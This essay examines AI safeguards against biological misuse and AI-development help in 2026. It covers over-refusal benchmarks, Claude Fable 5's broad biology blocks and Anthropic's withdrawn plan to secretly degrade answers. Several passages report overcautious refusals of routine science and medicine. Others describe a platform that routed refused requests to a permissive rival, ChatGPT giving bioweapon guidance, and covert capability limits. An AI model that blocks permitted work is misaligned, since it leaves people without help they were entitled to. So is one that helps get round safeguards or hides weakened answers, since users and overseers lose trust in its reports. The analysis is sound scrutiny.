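Scientists increasingly give AI models whole tasks, such as analysing a dataset, instead of single questions. One block can then end the entire task. If each step of a harmless 10-step task independently had a 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 18% of such tasks would fail (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 107 tasks written by 14 experts. Sixty-one were routine tasks adapted from published research, including one that resembles developing an antivenom. The other 46 were fictional red-team tasks, in which the request looked innocent and the agent could discover the hazard only by examining the attached data. The researchers ran each task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent.

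The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks. Nearly all refused routine work more often than concealed hazards, and those that refused more of one also refused more of the other (correlation 0.91). Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model processed the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model declined 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react mainly to wording.

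That conclusion is plausible, but the design of the test favours it. The experts chose routine tasks full of words such as "pathogen" and wrote the red-team tasks to avoid such words. Any filter sensitive to wording would do badly on this set, even if it worked well on requests from real misusers, who may be less careful about their wording. The researchers also acknowledge that an ideal agent might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks.

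Many of the researchers work for LatchBio, whose software biologists use to analyse data, or for American Wetware, another biotechnology company. Both companies would gain from looser safeguards. LatchBio's own summary, *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, quotes American Wetware's Patrick Boyle describing the daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". This commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, but outsiders can see only two of the 107 tasks because the rest could help misusers.

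The researchers hope that models will eventually judge the biology themselves. When they asked agents to decide whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks, up from 13%. But GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks rose too, to 20% in one configuration, so the safety question may have made it more likely to refuse tasks in general. LatchBio reports that a later model, Grok 4.6, was the only one it had tested that refused more than half of the red-team tasks while answering more than half of the routine ones, and that it did so almost entirely through its own reasoning. No independent group has yet repeated that test.

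### A proposed common standard

Because each team uses its own tasks and labels, a company can quote whichever result suits it. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed a remedy in June 2026. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations, which cover these points:

- Companies should report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, with the false-positive rate on harmless requests. They should also report how easily people can get round the safeguards and what the model can do when they succeed.
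- They should report separately on each version of a product, because the same model may have different safeguards for different customers.
- They should state in advance how safeguards will tighten as a model's uplift grows, and how they will reassess them after new findings.
- They should offer vetted access to researchers as models become more useful to science, with extra oversight wherever they relax the safeguards.

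The requirement to report false positives would probably have the largest effect, because a company that publishes only how many attacks it stops can block harmless work without making its published results look worse. Reporting by product also matters, because a single figure for the model behind Claude Fable and Claude Mythos would hide the difference between what the public and vetted organisations can do with it.

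GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would rate whether a product is safe enough against a given kind of misuser by combining such results with checks on users and monitoring after release. GovAI describes this part as preliminary, since current tests mostly cover the model and its filters.

The proposal builds on existing work on reporting. For *STREAM*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts on how companies should describe their tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, has since set up a working group on such tests with experts from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. Someone would still need to decide which requests in a shared benchmark are harmless, and the Gemini example shows how much depends on that decision. Companies could also train their models to do well on a known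 set of questions, so part of the set would have to stay secret and change regularly.

### One question about clinical metagenomics

Practising scientists have also run smaller comparisons. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, describes one from September. Quick, a molecular biologist, asked several models about clinical metagenomics, which identifies the microbes in a patient's sample by sequencing all the DNA in it. Most of that DNA is human, so laboratories sometimes burst the human cells with a soap-like plant compound and then destroy their DNA. Quick wanted to know how this works and why it works best in very salty conditions.

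Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 answered, and Quick graded its report at 75%. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each earned 85% at their highest effort setting. DeepSeek's report cost 5 cents, compared with $2.15 for Opus 5's.

Opus 5.5 blocked a harmless medical question that a researcher could get answered well elsewhere for very little money. This single case shows that such a refusal can happen, but not how often. One refusal in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. This uncertainty matters here because Constantinides reports that Claude's safeguards were erratic even within a single week.

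The grades are even weaker evidence. Quick wrote the question and graded the answers, apparently knowing which model had produced each one, and nobody else checked the grades. The models were also run at different effort settings. At "high", the setting used for Opus 5, Kimi K3 tied with it at 75% and the other open-weight models scored between 60% and 70%. The comparison supports the claim that open-weight models are good enough to be useful for this kind of question, but not that they are better than Claude.

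### If downloadable models answer anyway

The strongest practical objection to restriction is that a would-be misuser refused by one company's model can download another, and BioTIER provides the best evidence for it. Every open-weight model tested refused fewer than half of the dangerous requests, and DeepSeek-V3.1 alone usually answered 379 of the 398. Adding five more permissive models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio, which supports restrictions, concedes that the best safeguards offer "little practical security" if highly capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available.

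The researchers recorded whether a model gave a substantive answer but not whether the answer was correct or useful, so many of the 379 answers could be wrong or unhelpful. Restricting a stronger model still prevents any extra help it could give beyond the best open-weight alternative.

That advantage doesn't last long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. As of October 2026, its *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity. Neither figure is specific to biology, but if the lag there is in the same range, an open-weight model would match Claude Fable 5's June 2026 abilities between October 2026 and January 2027.

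Supporters of restriction reply that even a few months give defenders time to prepare. The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is a precedent from cybersecurity. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says the release gave defenders time to find and repair weaknesses, but calls it an ad hoc success that depended on one company's choice.

The reply is less convincing for biology, where defences take longer to build. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in days, but a new vaccine or a national system for detecting outbreaks usually takes far more than four months. A continuing lag still helps, because each new generation of models gives defenders another head start. But they benefit only if they can use the stronger model, and the filters may block those the company hasn't vetted.

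Critics answer that restrictions also push researchers towards models with few working safeguards. Constantinides and Quick advise scientists whose field Anthropic's classifier treats as risky to find a backup model, but no good count exists of how many have. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But those figures cover every kind of user, and the main attraction was price.

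A biologist doing harmless work creates no danger by switching to an open-weight model, and a good alternative makes being blocked less disruptive. The indirect effects are more worrying. Once scientists run a model on their own computers, no company can notice a suspicious pattern of requests. Laboratories that build their routines around such models may not return to hosted ones when the safeguards improve. Their use of these models also rewards developers who spend little on safety.

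The objection is therefore strongest for help that open-weight models already give well, such as explaining a standard laboratory method. Blocking that help slows researchers and stops almost nobody. The objection is much weaker for abilities that only the newest closed models have. GovAI wants companies to state how they will tighten safeguards as models improve. The short lag is a good reason for them to also state when they will loosen a safeguard, for example once a freely downloadable model can do the same work.

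## What happened when Claude Fable 5 blocked biology and medicine

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a broad restriction in public use. When Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, its safeguards sent almost every biology question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user each time. NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models* reports that the company suspended the model on June 12 after an order from the US government. The public could not use it for almost three weeks, until the government withdrew its limits around July 1, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. Excluding this suspension, biologists worked under the strictest rules for roughly 40 days before Anthropic loosened them on August 7.

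Besides its worry about expert teams, Anthropic cited its models' growing skill at scientific tasks to justify the broad block. In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic's newest models beat specialised protein models without being trained for the task. The result shows real scientific ability, but shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the test falls far short of showing that the models could design a dangerous virus.

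Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly. It later said that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone. Compared with that delay, the block took little from most biologists, because they would have been using an older model either way. Anthropic made sales earlier, and users in other fields got a better model sooner. This is a good defence of a temporary block, but it weakens the longer the block lasts.

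### How a near-total block fits inside 5%

The average that Anthropic gave at the launch, under 5% of sessions, covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that most biology and chemistry requests would go to the older model. Both statements can be true, as this example with invented numbers shows:

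| Subject of the session | Share of all sessions | Share of these that trigger a fallback | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 3% | 95% | 2.85 points |
| Cybersecurity | 2% | 50% | 1.00 point |
| Everything else | 95% | 0.5% | 0.48 points |
| All sessions | 100% | | 4.3% |

In this example, a biologist almost never completes a session on the stronger model, but the company can truthfully report that more than 95% of all sessions run without a fallback. Halving the fallback rate for biologists would lower the overall rate by only 1.4 percentage points.

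The average is also calculated per session rather than per person. A programmer may start hundreds of sessions in a month, while a biologist who gives up on the first day adds only one. As blocked users leave, the average improves even if the classifier stays the same. Separate figures for each scientific field would avoid most of this problem, as would the share of users who hit a fallback in most of their sessions, but the launch announcement included neither.

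### What users ran into

Users began complaining within a day. On June 10, the question "What is protein?" set off a fallback, though it got a normal answer by the time Understanding AI published its article later that week. One user posted a screenshot of the model refusing to answer "Tell me about mitochondria", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Others complained about blocks on mathematics and on questions about the document Anthropic had published describing the model.

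The most detailed complaint came from Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the nonprofit Jackson Laboratory. He told the Journal that Fable 5 refused every query: "I can't even say the word 'cancer'—or the word 'hello.'" He suspected that the cause was his chat history, which included biological topics. Nobody outside Anthropic could check this, but it is plausible, since a classifier that reads earlier messages along with the new one could flag a greeting from someone who usually writes about tumours.

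Unutmaz lost the stronger model, but if the system worked as Anthropic described, he should still have received answers from Opus 4.8. The case still shows how a restriction on topics can become a restriction on people. A cancer researcher who can't use the model for anything also loses its help with grant budgets and computer code, which the safeguards were never meant to cover. Unutmaz called it "a nightmare scenario" that one company could decide which questions people may ask.

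The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* adds that the excessive blocking became a running joke over the following weeks, as users reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

These reports show that the blocks reached school-level biology, as Anthropic admits, but they are much weaker evidence of how badly research suffered. People post the most absurd refusals, and a screenshot of a blocked question about mitochondria gets more attention than a virologist's account of losing a week of work. None of the published complaints from June measures lost time or describes an abandoned project. The people whose work was most affected may also have had reasons to stay quiet, such as keeping unpublished work private.

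### The hantavirus outbreak

A Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2026 found that Claude's limits had interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak (summarised in Vivek, 2026, *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*). Hantaviruses spread mainly from rodents and can cause fatal lung or kidney disease.

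*Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a forum thread from May 2026, describes a user who could ask Claude about hantavirus itself, but the system flagged the chat as soon as the questions turned to developing a vaccine. The summary doesn't name the model, but the dates point to one older than Fable 5, which came out a month later and was available for only three days in June.

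If the CDC researchers were using an older model, the case is more troubling for Anthropic's general approach, because even the narrower safeguards on earlier models, which the company designed to stop help with known weapons, would have hindered a public health agency. Reducing Fable 5's safety margin wouldn't fix that, because a classifier that reads only the text has little information to distinguish vaccine work from misuse.

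Anthropic had allowed exemptions for vetted users since 2025, and a national health agency is a very clear candidate for one. The agency would need the exemption before an outbreak, because a two-week check may come too late. The published accounts leave out what the researchers asked, how long the blocks delayed them and whether they switched to another model, so it is unclear from them whether the blocks affected anyone's health.

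### The August rewrite

The August 7 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic expected it to reduce total fallbacks by 67% on Claude.ai, its chat service; 55% on Cowork, an agent for office work; 17% on Claude Code, its programming agent; and 7% on the developer platform, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software.

Most of this spread probably comes from what people do with each product. Suppose that biology fallbacks fell by 85% everywhere and that other fallbacks stayed the same. Dividing the total fall by 0.85 then gives the share of fallbacks that concerned biology before the update:

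| Product | Expected fall in all fallbacks | Implied share that concerned biology before |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% |

On this reading, about four in five fallbacks on the chat service came from biology questions, including ones about people's health or homework. Programmers mostly set off the cybersecurity safeguards, which the update didn't change.

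Alternatively, biology fallbacks may have fallen by less than 85% on the products that professionals use. The new rules still divert work such as analysing viral genomes, which a professional might do through the developer platform. If biology accounted for 20% of the platform's fallbacks before the update and those fell by only 35%, the platform's total would still have dropped by 7%. Which explanation is right matters to biotechnology companies, but Anthropic's figures fit both.

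Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The 85% therefore describes a user with an average mix of biology questions. A student may have seen a larger improvement than that, and a virologist may have seen none.

The November 2026 models kept the same division, and protein design was still limited to vetted users of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals looser biology safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Stricter rules may also have spread beyond Fable. Opus 5.5's refusal of the metagenomics question is only one case, but it suggests that choosing a model outside the Fable line doesn't always avoid a restriction.

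### Patients and doctors

Fable 5's safeguards used a classifier that covered almost all of biology and therefore most of medicine, though medicine was never their target. Anthropic's examples of what would improve in August included interpreting laboratory results and understanding symptoms, so patients with such questions had evidently been losing access to the stronger model since the launch.

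How much they lost depends on how much better Fable 5 is at medicine than Opus 4.8, and neither the launch announcement nor the August one measures that gap. Someone who wants to know what a high cholesterol reading means probably lost almost nothing, because weaker models handle such questions well. A patient with a rare disease and a long, confusing history could have lost more, because Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex.

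Anthropic also promised healthcare professionals more support on clinical tasks, but the categories that remain restricted overlap with ordinary hospital work. Toxicology is a medical specialty as well as a research field, and its doctors treat overdoses and snakebites. Virology includes choosing a drug for a patient with a resistant infection. Anthropic didn't explain in its August announcement where treatment ends and restricted research begins. Emergency doctors have little time to rephrase a question, and little reason to care which model answers it as long as the answer is right.

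Companies also have rules about medical advice that are unrelated to weapons. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies bar people from using its services to provide tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. When journalists interpreted this to mean that ChatGPT would stop discussing health, OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour hadn't changed. Anthropic's September 2025 policy treats healthcare as a high-risk use, so a business that offers Claude's medical guidance to consumers must have a qualified professional review it first and must disclose that AI was involved.

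These rules on medical advice exist because an answer might be wrong and hurt the patient, whereas the biology classifiers block answers that might be correct and help someone do harm. A doctor's review can catch a wrong dose, but it doesn't help when an answer is dangerous because it is accurate. The medical rules also apply mainly to those who offer advice to others, so a patient can still describe symptoms to a chatbot and get a specific reply. Fable 5's biology classifier probably restricted patients more in the summer of 2026 than any rule about medical advice did.

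### OpenAI's different balance

OpenAI faced the same choice but leaned toward answering. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which also draws on the Wall Street Journal's investigation, reports that executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. OpenAI had internally rated GPT-5 high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. The company lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release.

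Hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about biological weapons or poisons over about a year, and some received step-by-step guidance that employees thought high-school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't report them to the authorities. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* notes that US law generally doesn't require companies to report such requests, and that OpenAI says it contacts law enforcement when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm.

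Public complaints about the two companies reflect this difference. In 2026, Anthropic's critics were mostly scientists who couldn't get answers, while OpenAI's critics objected that the wrong people could get them. The results of the refusal tests in BioTIER are also consistent with this difference.

The tests by Wintermute and colleagues showed that biologists still run into blocks with OpenAI's models, particularly when they hand whole tasks to an agent. A scientist who switched from Fable 5 to ChatGPT in June would probably have found the conversation easier, but could still have lost a long automated job to a block.

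The Journal's evidence about OpenAI comes partly from people inside the company who had seen flagged conversations, whereas anyone can post a screenshot of Fable 5 refusing a request. Outsiders can easily see when a model refuses a harmless request but hardly ever see when it answers a dangerous one, so a company that refuses too much will tend to look worse in public than one that refuses too little, until someone leaks. The count of hundreds includes only the people OpenAI noticed, and it doesn't show whether the answers gave them anything they couldn't have found with a search engine.

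### The accounts Anthropic closed

In September 2026, Anthropic published what it believes is the first disclosure by any private company of possible biological weapons research on its own platform. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases, but Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

| Research | What the safeguards did | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
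| Grant application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | The classifier blocked it | A resale platform served dozens of life scientists, and its operator was back within days of a ban |
| Study of how bird flu adapts to mammals | Safeguards on stronger models kept the work on two of the weakest | Thousands of messages over several weeks, with mainly clerical help |
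| Grant application on how relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Let it through | Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| Catalogue of venom molecules and a system for improving them | Mostly let it through, by design | The stated aim was new painkillers and other medicines |
| Computer redesign of several toxins | Mostly let it through, by design | The researcher asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports |

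Anthropic wrote that the people involved are working scientists and that "we do not assert that they intended harm". The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company doesn't know whether the work was meant for weapons. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, went much further and called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. The published evidence doesn't support that description of all five cases.

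Anthropic was suspicious mostly because of who the users seemed to be and how they behaved. The mosquito-borne virus project, for example, was to take place at a military research institute, and users in several of the cases disguised their location. Common Dreams, citing NBC News, reports that the company suspected government ties or concealment in all five cases. But people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service have to disguise their location to use Claude for anything, so concealment is weak evidence of a weapons programme. Asking Claude to obscure a toxin's identity is more suspicious, though a scientist might also do that to protect unpublished results.

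Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A link to such an institution is therefore weak evidence of a project's purpose.

A user's intent may be impossible to establish even with a full record of their conversations. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Someone in that position could sincerely tell an AI company that they were working on a vaccine.

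In both toxin cases, Anthropic's formal reason for closing the accounts was that they had got around its regional limits. A scientist doing the same venom research in a supported country might well have kept the account. These bans seem fair enough as enforcement of a sales policy, but they don't show what kind of biology Anthropic considers unacceptable.

Anthropic's classifiers let through most of the requests in three of the five cases, and the company closed the accounts afterwards. Some coverage suggested that the safeguards had stopped all of this work. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, refers to five chats that Anthropic "voluntarily blocked". Gounder's main point, that no law requires these decisions, still holds. Greg Casar, a member of Congress quoted by Common Dreams, objected to relying on companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily.

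The bird flu case is the strongest evidence in favour of restrictions, because a real user doing work of serious concern got much weaker help than Anthropic's best models could have given. The first case is less encouraging. The platform's developer built a system that recognised requests Claude would refuse and sent them to a more permissive rival. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had described as a fix for excessive refusals. The blocks hindered these users but didn't stop their work.

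None of the five cases involved Fable 5, but this doesn't show that its stricter safeguards worked, because four of the cases came to light in May, before the model existed. The cases do show why Anthropic wanted a broader classifier, since the older one did little to stop experts from redesigning toxins. Anthropic also argues that a classifier can't both allow the benefits of such work and prevent the harm, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second, because these users went to great lengths to obtain false identities and could also falsify an application to such a programme.

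### What the company's figures leave out

Anthropic has published more about Fable 5's biology safeguards than most companies publish about theirs, but nearly all its numbers measure how often the system intervenes. It has not published how often the safeguards miss dangerous requests in real use. In August, it said it had verified that the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't say how often the classifier failed to. Readers of the announcement therefore can't tell whether the update, which cuts fallbacks by 85%, also lets through more dangerous requests, or how many.

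False negatives are hard to count because nobody knows about a missed request unless someone looks for it. If an auditor reads 10,000 randomly chosen conversations that the classifier didn't flag and finds nothing dangerous, the true rate of dangerous conversations among those not flagged could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). At that rate, 10 million unflagged conversations would include 3,000 missed cases, so random reading isn't a practical way to rule out a rare danger.

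An auditor could do better by focusing on conversations about pathogens and toxins, and by sending test requests for which experts had already agreed on the correct handling. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so the conversations needed for such a study exist. But outsiders would be reading private conversations, including patients' medical questions, so an audit would need strict privacy rules.

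For now, the company decides what to count and reports the result. Its launch announcement described attempts by outsiders to defeat the cybersecurity safeguards, including more than 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses. It reported nothing comparable for biology. Weber saw the account of the five closed cases before publication, but the company wrote that account and chose the cases, so this review was not an audit of its classifier.

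The number of false positives depends on how Anthropic defines them. The company intends the classifier to catch dual-use research, so when Fable 5 blocks a virologist working on a vaccine, Anthropic can count the decision as correct, even though the virologist would call it a false positive. Anthropic could therefore reduce its own false-positive rate to zero while that virologist still got no answer from the stronger model.

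## Limits on AI-development help, and whether limits may be hidden

Anthropic planned to weaken Fable 5's answers on frontier AI development without telling the users whose requests it flagged. When the model's safeguards blocked a biology question, by contrast, the user saw a notice. Understanding AI found the plan on page 13 of the system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model on June 9, 2026. The company gave up the secrecy less than two days later.

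### What Anthropic announced and withdrew

The safeguard covered requests aimed at building frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (which feed a new model the text it first learns from), infrastructure for spreading training across many chips, and the design of those chips.

Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original. Flagged requests would stay with Fable 5, and the system would make the model less effective by methods such as these:

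- Prompt modification changes the instructions that the model reads along with the user's request.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers, v, that the system adds to the model's internal activations, h. The model then continues from h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights to change the model's behaviour, at much less cost than retraining all of it.

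With any of these, the user would get what looked like an ordinary attempt to help. Anthropic (2026) reports in the revised card that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what it calls apparent distress in the model. It adds that the model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version than without the safeguard.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few organisations could be heavy. If they made up 0.1% of customers and sent average traffic, about 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. If they sent ten times the average, about 3% would.

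Researchers began protesting within hours of the launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson apologised the next day and said the company had made the wrong tradeoff. A forum user called frb reproduced the company's fuller statement in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. In that statement, released at 05:56 UTC on June 11 (late Wednesday evening in California), the company promised that from that week, flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8 and users would see this every time.

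Anthropic corrected the system card on June 11 and recorded the change in a changelog. The corrected section on these safeguards omits the hidden methods and both estimates, so anyone who wants the original plan has to rely on people who quoted it.

### Three reasons for the limit

Anthropic gave different reasons at different times, and they don't support secrecy equally well.

The card's main reason was that Claude could speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Anthropic took this from a section on acceleration in its February 2026 Risk Report, and acknowledged that it was uncertain how severe the risk is. This is a reason to withhold help, but hiding the limit reduces the risk further only if careless developers would otherwise get around it. A developer who sees a refusal and switches to a weaker model loses the extra speed anyway.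 The safeguard was also triggered by the subject of a request, so a cautious laboratory would have received the same weakened answers as a reckless one.

The second reason was contractual. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that a technical limit would be effective against those most willing to break the terms. But a company can enforce a contract openly by refusing the request or closing the account. Hidden enforcement goes well beyond declining to help, because a rival may act on poor advice and waste weeks of computing time. A customer whom the classifier had flagged by mistake would suffer the same loss.

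Anthropic gave its third reason after the protests. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*) that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that the company did not want adversaries to use Claude to improve their own chips. Of the three reasons, this one best supports secrecy, because a state-backed group can open accounts under false names and keep testing a visible limit until it finds a way around it.

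Even so, it would justify secrecy only for a small set of suspected users and tasks. The safeguard Anthropic launched covered training pipelines for everyone, including American universities. Anthropic had also announced the plan in a public document, so a foreign laboratory would have known to compare Fable's answers with another model's. Ordinary programmers who don't read system cards were the users least likely to know about the plan.

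### The case against hidden limits

Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton University, told the Wall Street Journal (in a report carried by Mint) that the response was one of "uniform disdain" and that much of the anger was justified. "Uniform" is a slight exaggeration, since Goldman notes that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at Wharton, praised the model without dwelling on the restrictions. But the critics included safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic and some of the company's former staff.

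One complaint was that hidden limits make measurements unreliable. A test of whether AI can do AI research consists largely of the tasks this safeguard was meant to detect. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 such tasks, but the system secretly weakens its answers on 20 of the 100. If the model solves only 6 of those 20 instead of 12, its score drops to 54, and the testers can't tell that its answers were weakened. They would underestimate how much the model could speed up AI development, which is the ability Anthropic was worried about.

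Anthropic lets selected outside evaluators test versions of its models with some protections removed, so this problem would mostly affect academics who use the public product. A visible fallback largely solves it because, as one user pointed out in the replies that frb copied, testers can now sort their results by which model answered each question.

Hidden limits could damage trust far beyond the requests they affect. Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel site and trained its search-ranking system, argues in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) that ordinary software companies now do work that only AI laboratories did a few years ago, and that Anthropic drew no clear line between the two. When Claude gives bad advice about a system like Ready's, the developer can't tell whether the model made a mistake, the problem has no solution, or a hidden policy applied.

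This suspicion is more reasonable for some users than for others. If 5% of Claude's answers are bad for ordinary reasons and every secretly weakened answer is also bad, hidden limits would account for about 0.6% of bad answers across all traffic, but about 90% at an organisation where the system weakened 30% of answers. Hidden limits would have affected most users very little, but no user could find out whether they were among those heavily affected.

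Hidden limits also make it harder to notice if a model misbehaves on its own. Anthropic's risk assessment in the same card covers the possibility of a misaligned model undermining research at other AI developers. A developer who caught Claude giving strangely poor help with a training run would have strong evidence of this, unless Anthropic was known to weaken such help on purpose. I find this the most serious safety objection because it doesn't depend on how the critics feel about Anthropic.

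Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and recently led such work at the research institute AI2, makes the argument about trust most forcefully in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert accepts that Anthropic may restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, however annoying the filters are, but calls a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned". Lambert asks why AI research didn't get a visible classifier like the other subjects, and suspects the company wanted to protect its market position. After the reversal, Lambert credited Anthropic with changing course quickly but thought the company had not fully repaired the broken trust.

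Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, warned followers that the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the argument that laboratories exaggerate dangers to justify monopolistic behaviour. If people believe that argument, they may also dismiss restrictions with better evidence behind them, such as those on help with known biological weapons.

Anthropic's own documents give some support to the suspicion that its motive was commercial. A section heading in the revised card calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic's current developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, explains the category as help with developing competing AI models, which the company's commercial terms restrict. That explanation doesn't mention careless developers or national security. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public about a week before the launch, so it had a good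 deal to gain from looking hard to copy.

None of this proves that the safety reason was a pretext, since a company can sincerely fear its rivals' carelessness and also profit from slowing them down. But outsiders can't tell the two motives apart when the same measure serves both. That is a reason to want more disclosure about limits on AI-development help than about limits in biology, where blocking a virologist gives Anthropic no advantage over other AI companies.

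The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends much of what Anthropic did. Thezvi argues that a company may legitimately keep its best product from helping competitors, even for mixed motives, and that most users should enjoy a better model that works about 95% of the time, but calls the secrecy a serious mistake. Thezvi also points out that every AI company trains its models to avoid some subjects in ways users can't see, and that companies often don't know what their own training has suppressed.

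That is a fair objection to demanding complete transparency, because no company could list every tendency that training has given a model. But a company can disclose a system it deliberately built to detect a particular use and make the answers worse.

### Laboratories' own use of their models

Anthropic did not apply the limit to itself, and it relies heavily on its models for the kind of work in which it restricts everyone else. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers still choose what to build and review the results, so this figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the total work.

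In the card, Anthropic justified the safeguard partly by recent models' ability to accelerate their own development, but also concluded that Mythos 5, the same underlying model, was not close to replacing the company's researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. These positions are in tension, though both can be true because a model may give a rival useful help long before it can do a researcher's whole job. They imply that Anthropic applies a much lower threshold to competitors' use of the model than to its own.

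Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite arrangement, in which the laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else would have access to it. He argued that the frontier by definition wouldn't advance under this arrangement, and that Anthropic's policy would advance it and increase the imbalance of power.

The proposal wouldn't necessarily stop progress. A second laboratory could use the best model to overtake the first, which could then use the new leader's model to retake the lead, and this could continue indefinitely. The leader could also keep improving its models by other means, and outsiders would have trouble checking how it used its own model internally.

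Howard's argument works better as a criticism. If the danger is that AI development as a whole moves too fast, limiting outsiders doesn't slow the fastest developer's own work. Anthropic would have to answer that it is safer than whoever would otherwise lead. Shortly before the launch, it had written in an essay that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but that it wouldn't pause alone because the least cautious developers might catch up. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes both the essay and the limits on Fable. Anthropic's position is coherent, but accepting it requires trusting the company's own judgment of how cautious it is.

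Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that the limits could harm other sciences. Someone who uses AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease often has to develop AI as well, and could lose help with both the AI work and the disease research. He believes that concentrating these abilities in a few companies slows scientific progress. Anthropic replied to this kind of criticism in general terms, saying that the limits don't affect the vast majority of machine-learning work.

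### Whether visible limits must be broader

Anthropic defended hidden limits by arguing that they would affect fewer users. When a fallback is visible, someone trying to evade the classifier can see whether each attempt worked. To stay effective, the classifier must therefore be robust, which takes time to achieve, and must cover more harmless requests. A hidden limit reveals less, so the company can apply it narrowly and release the model sooner.

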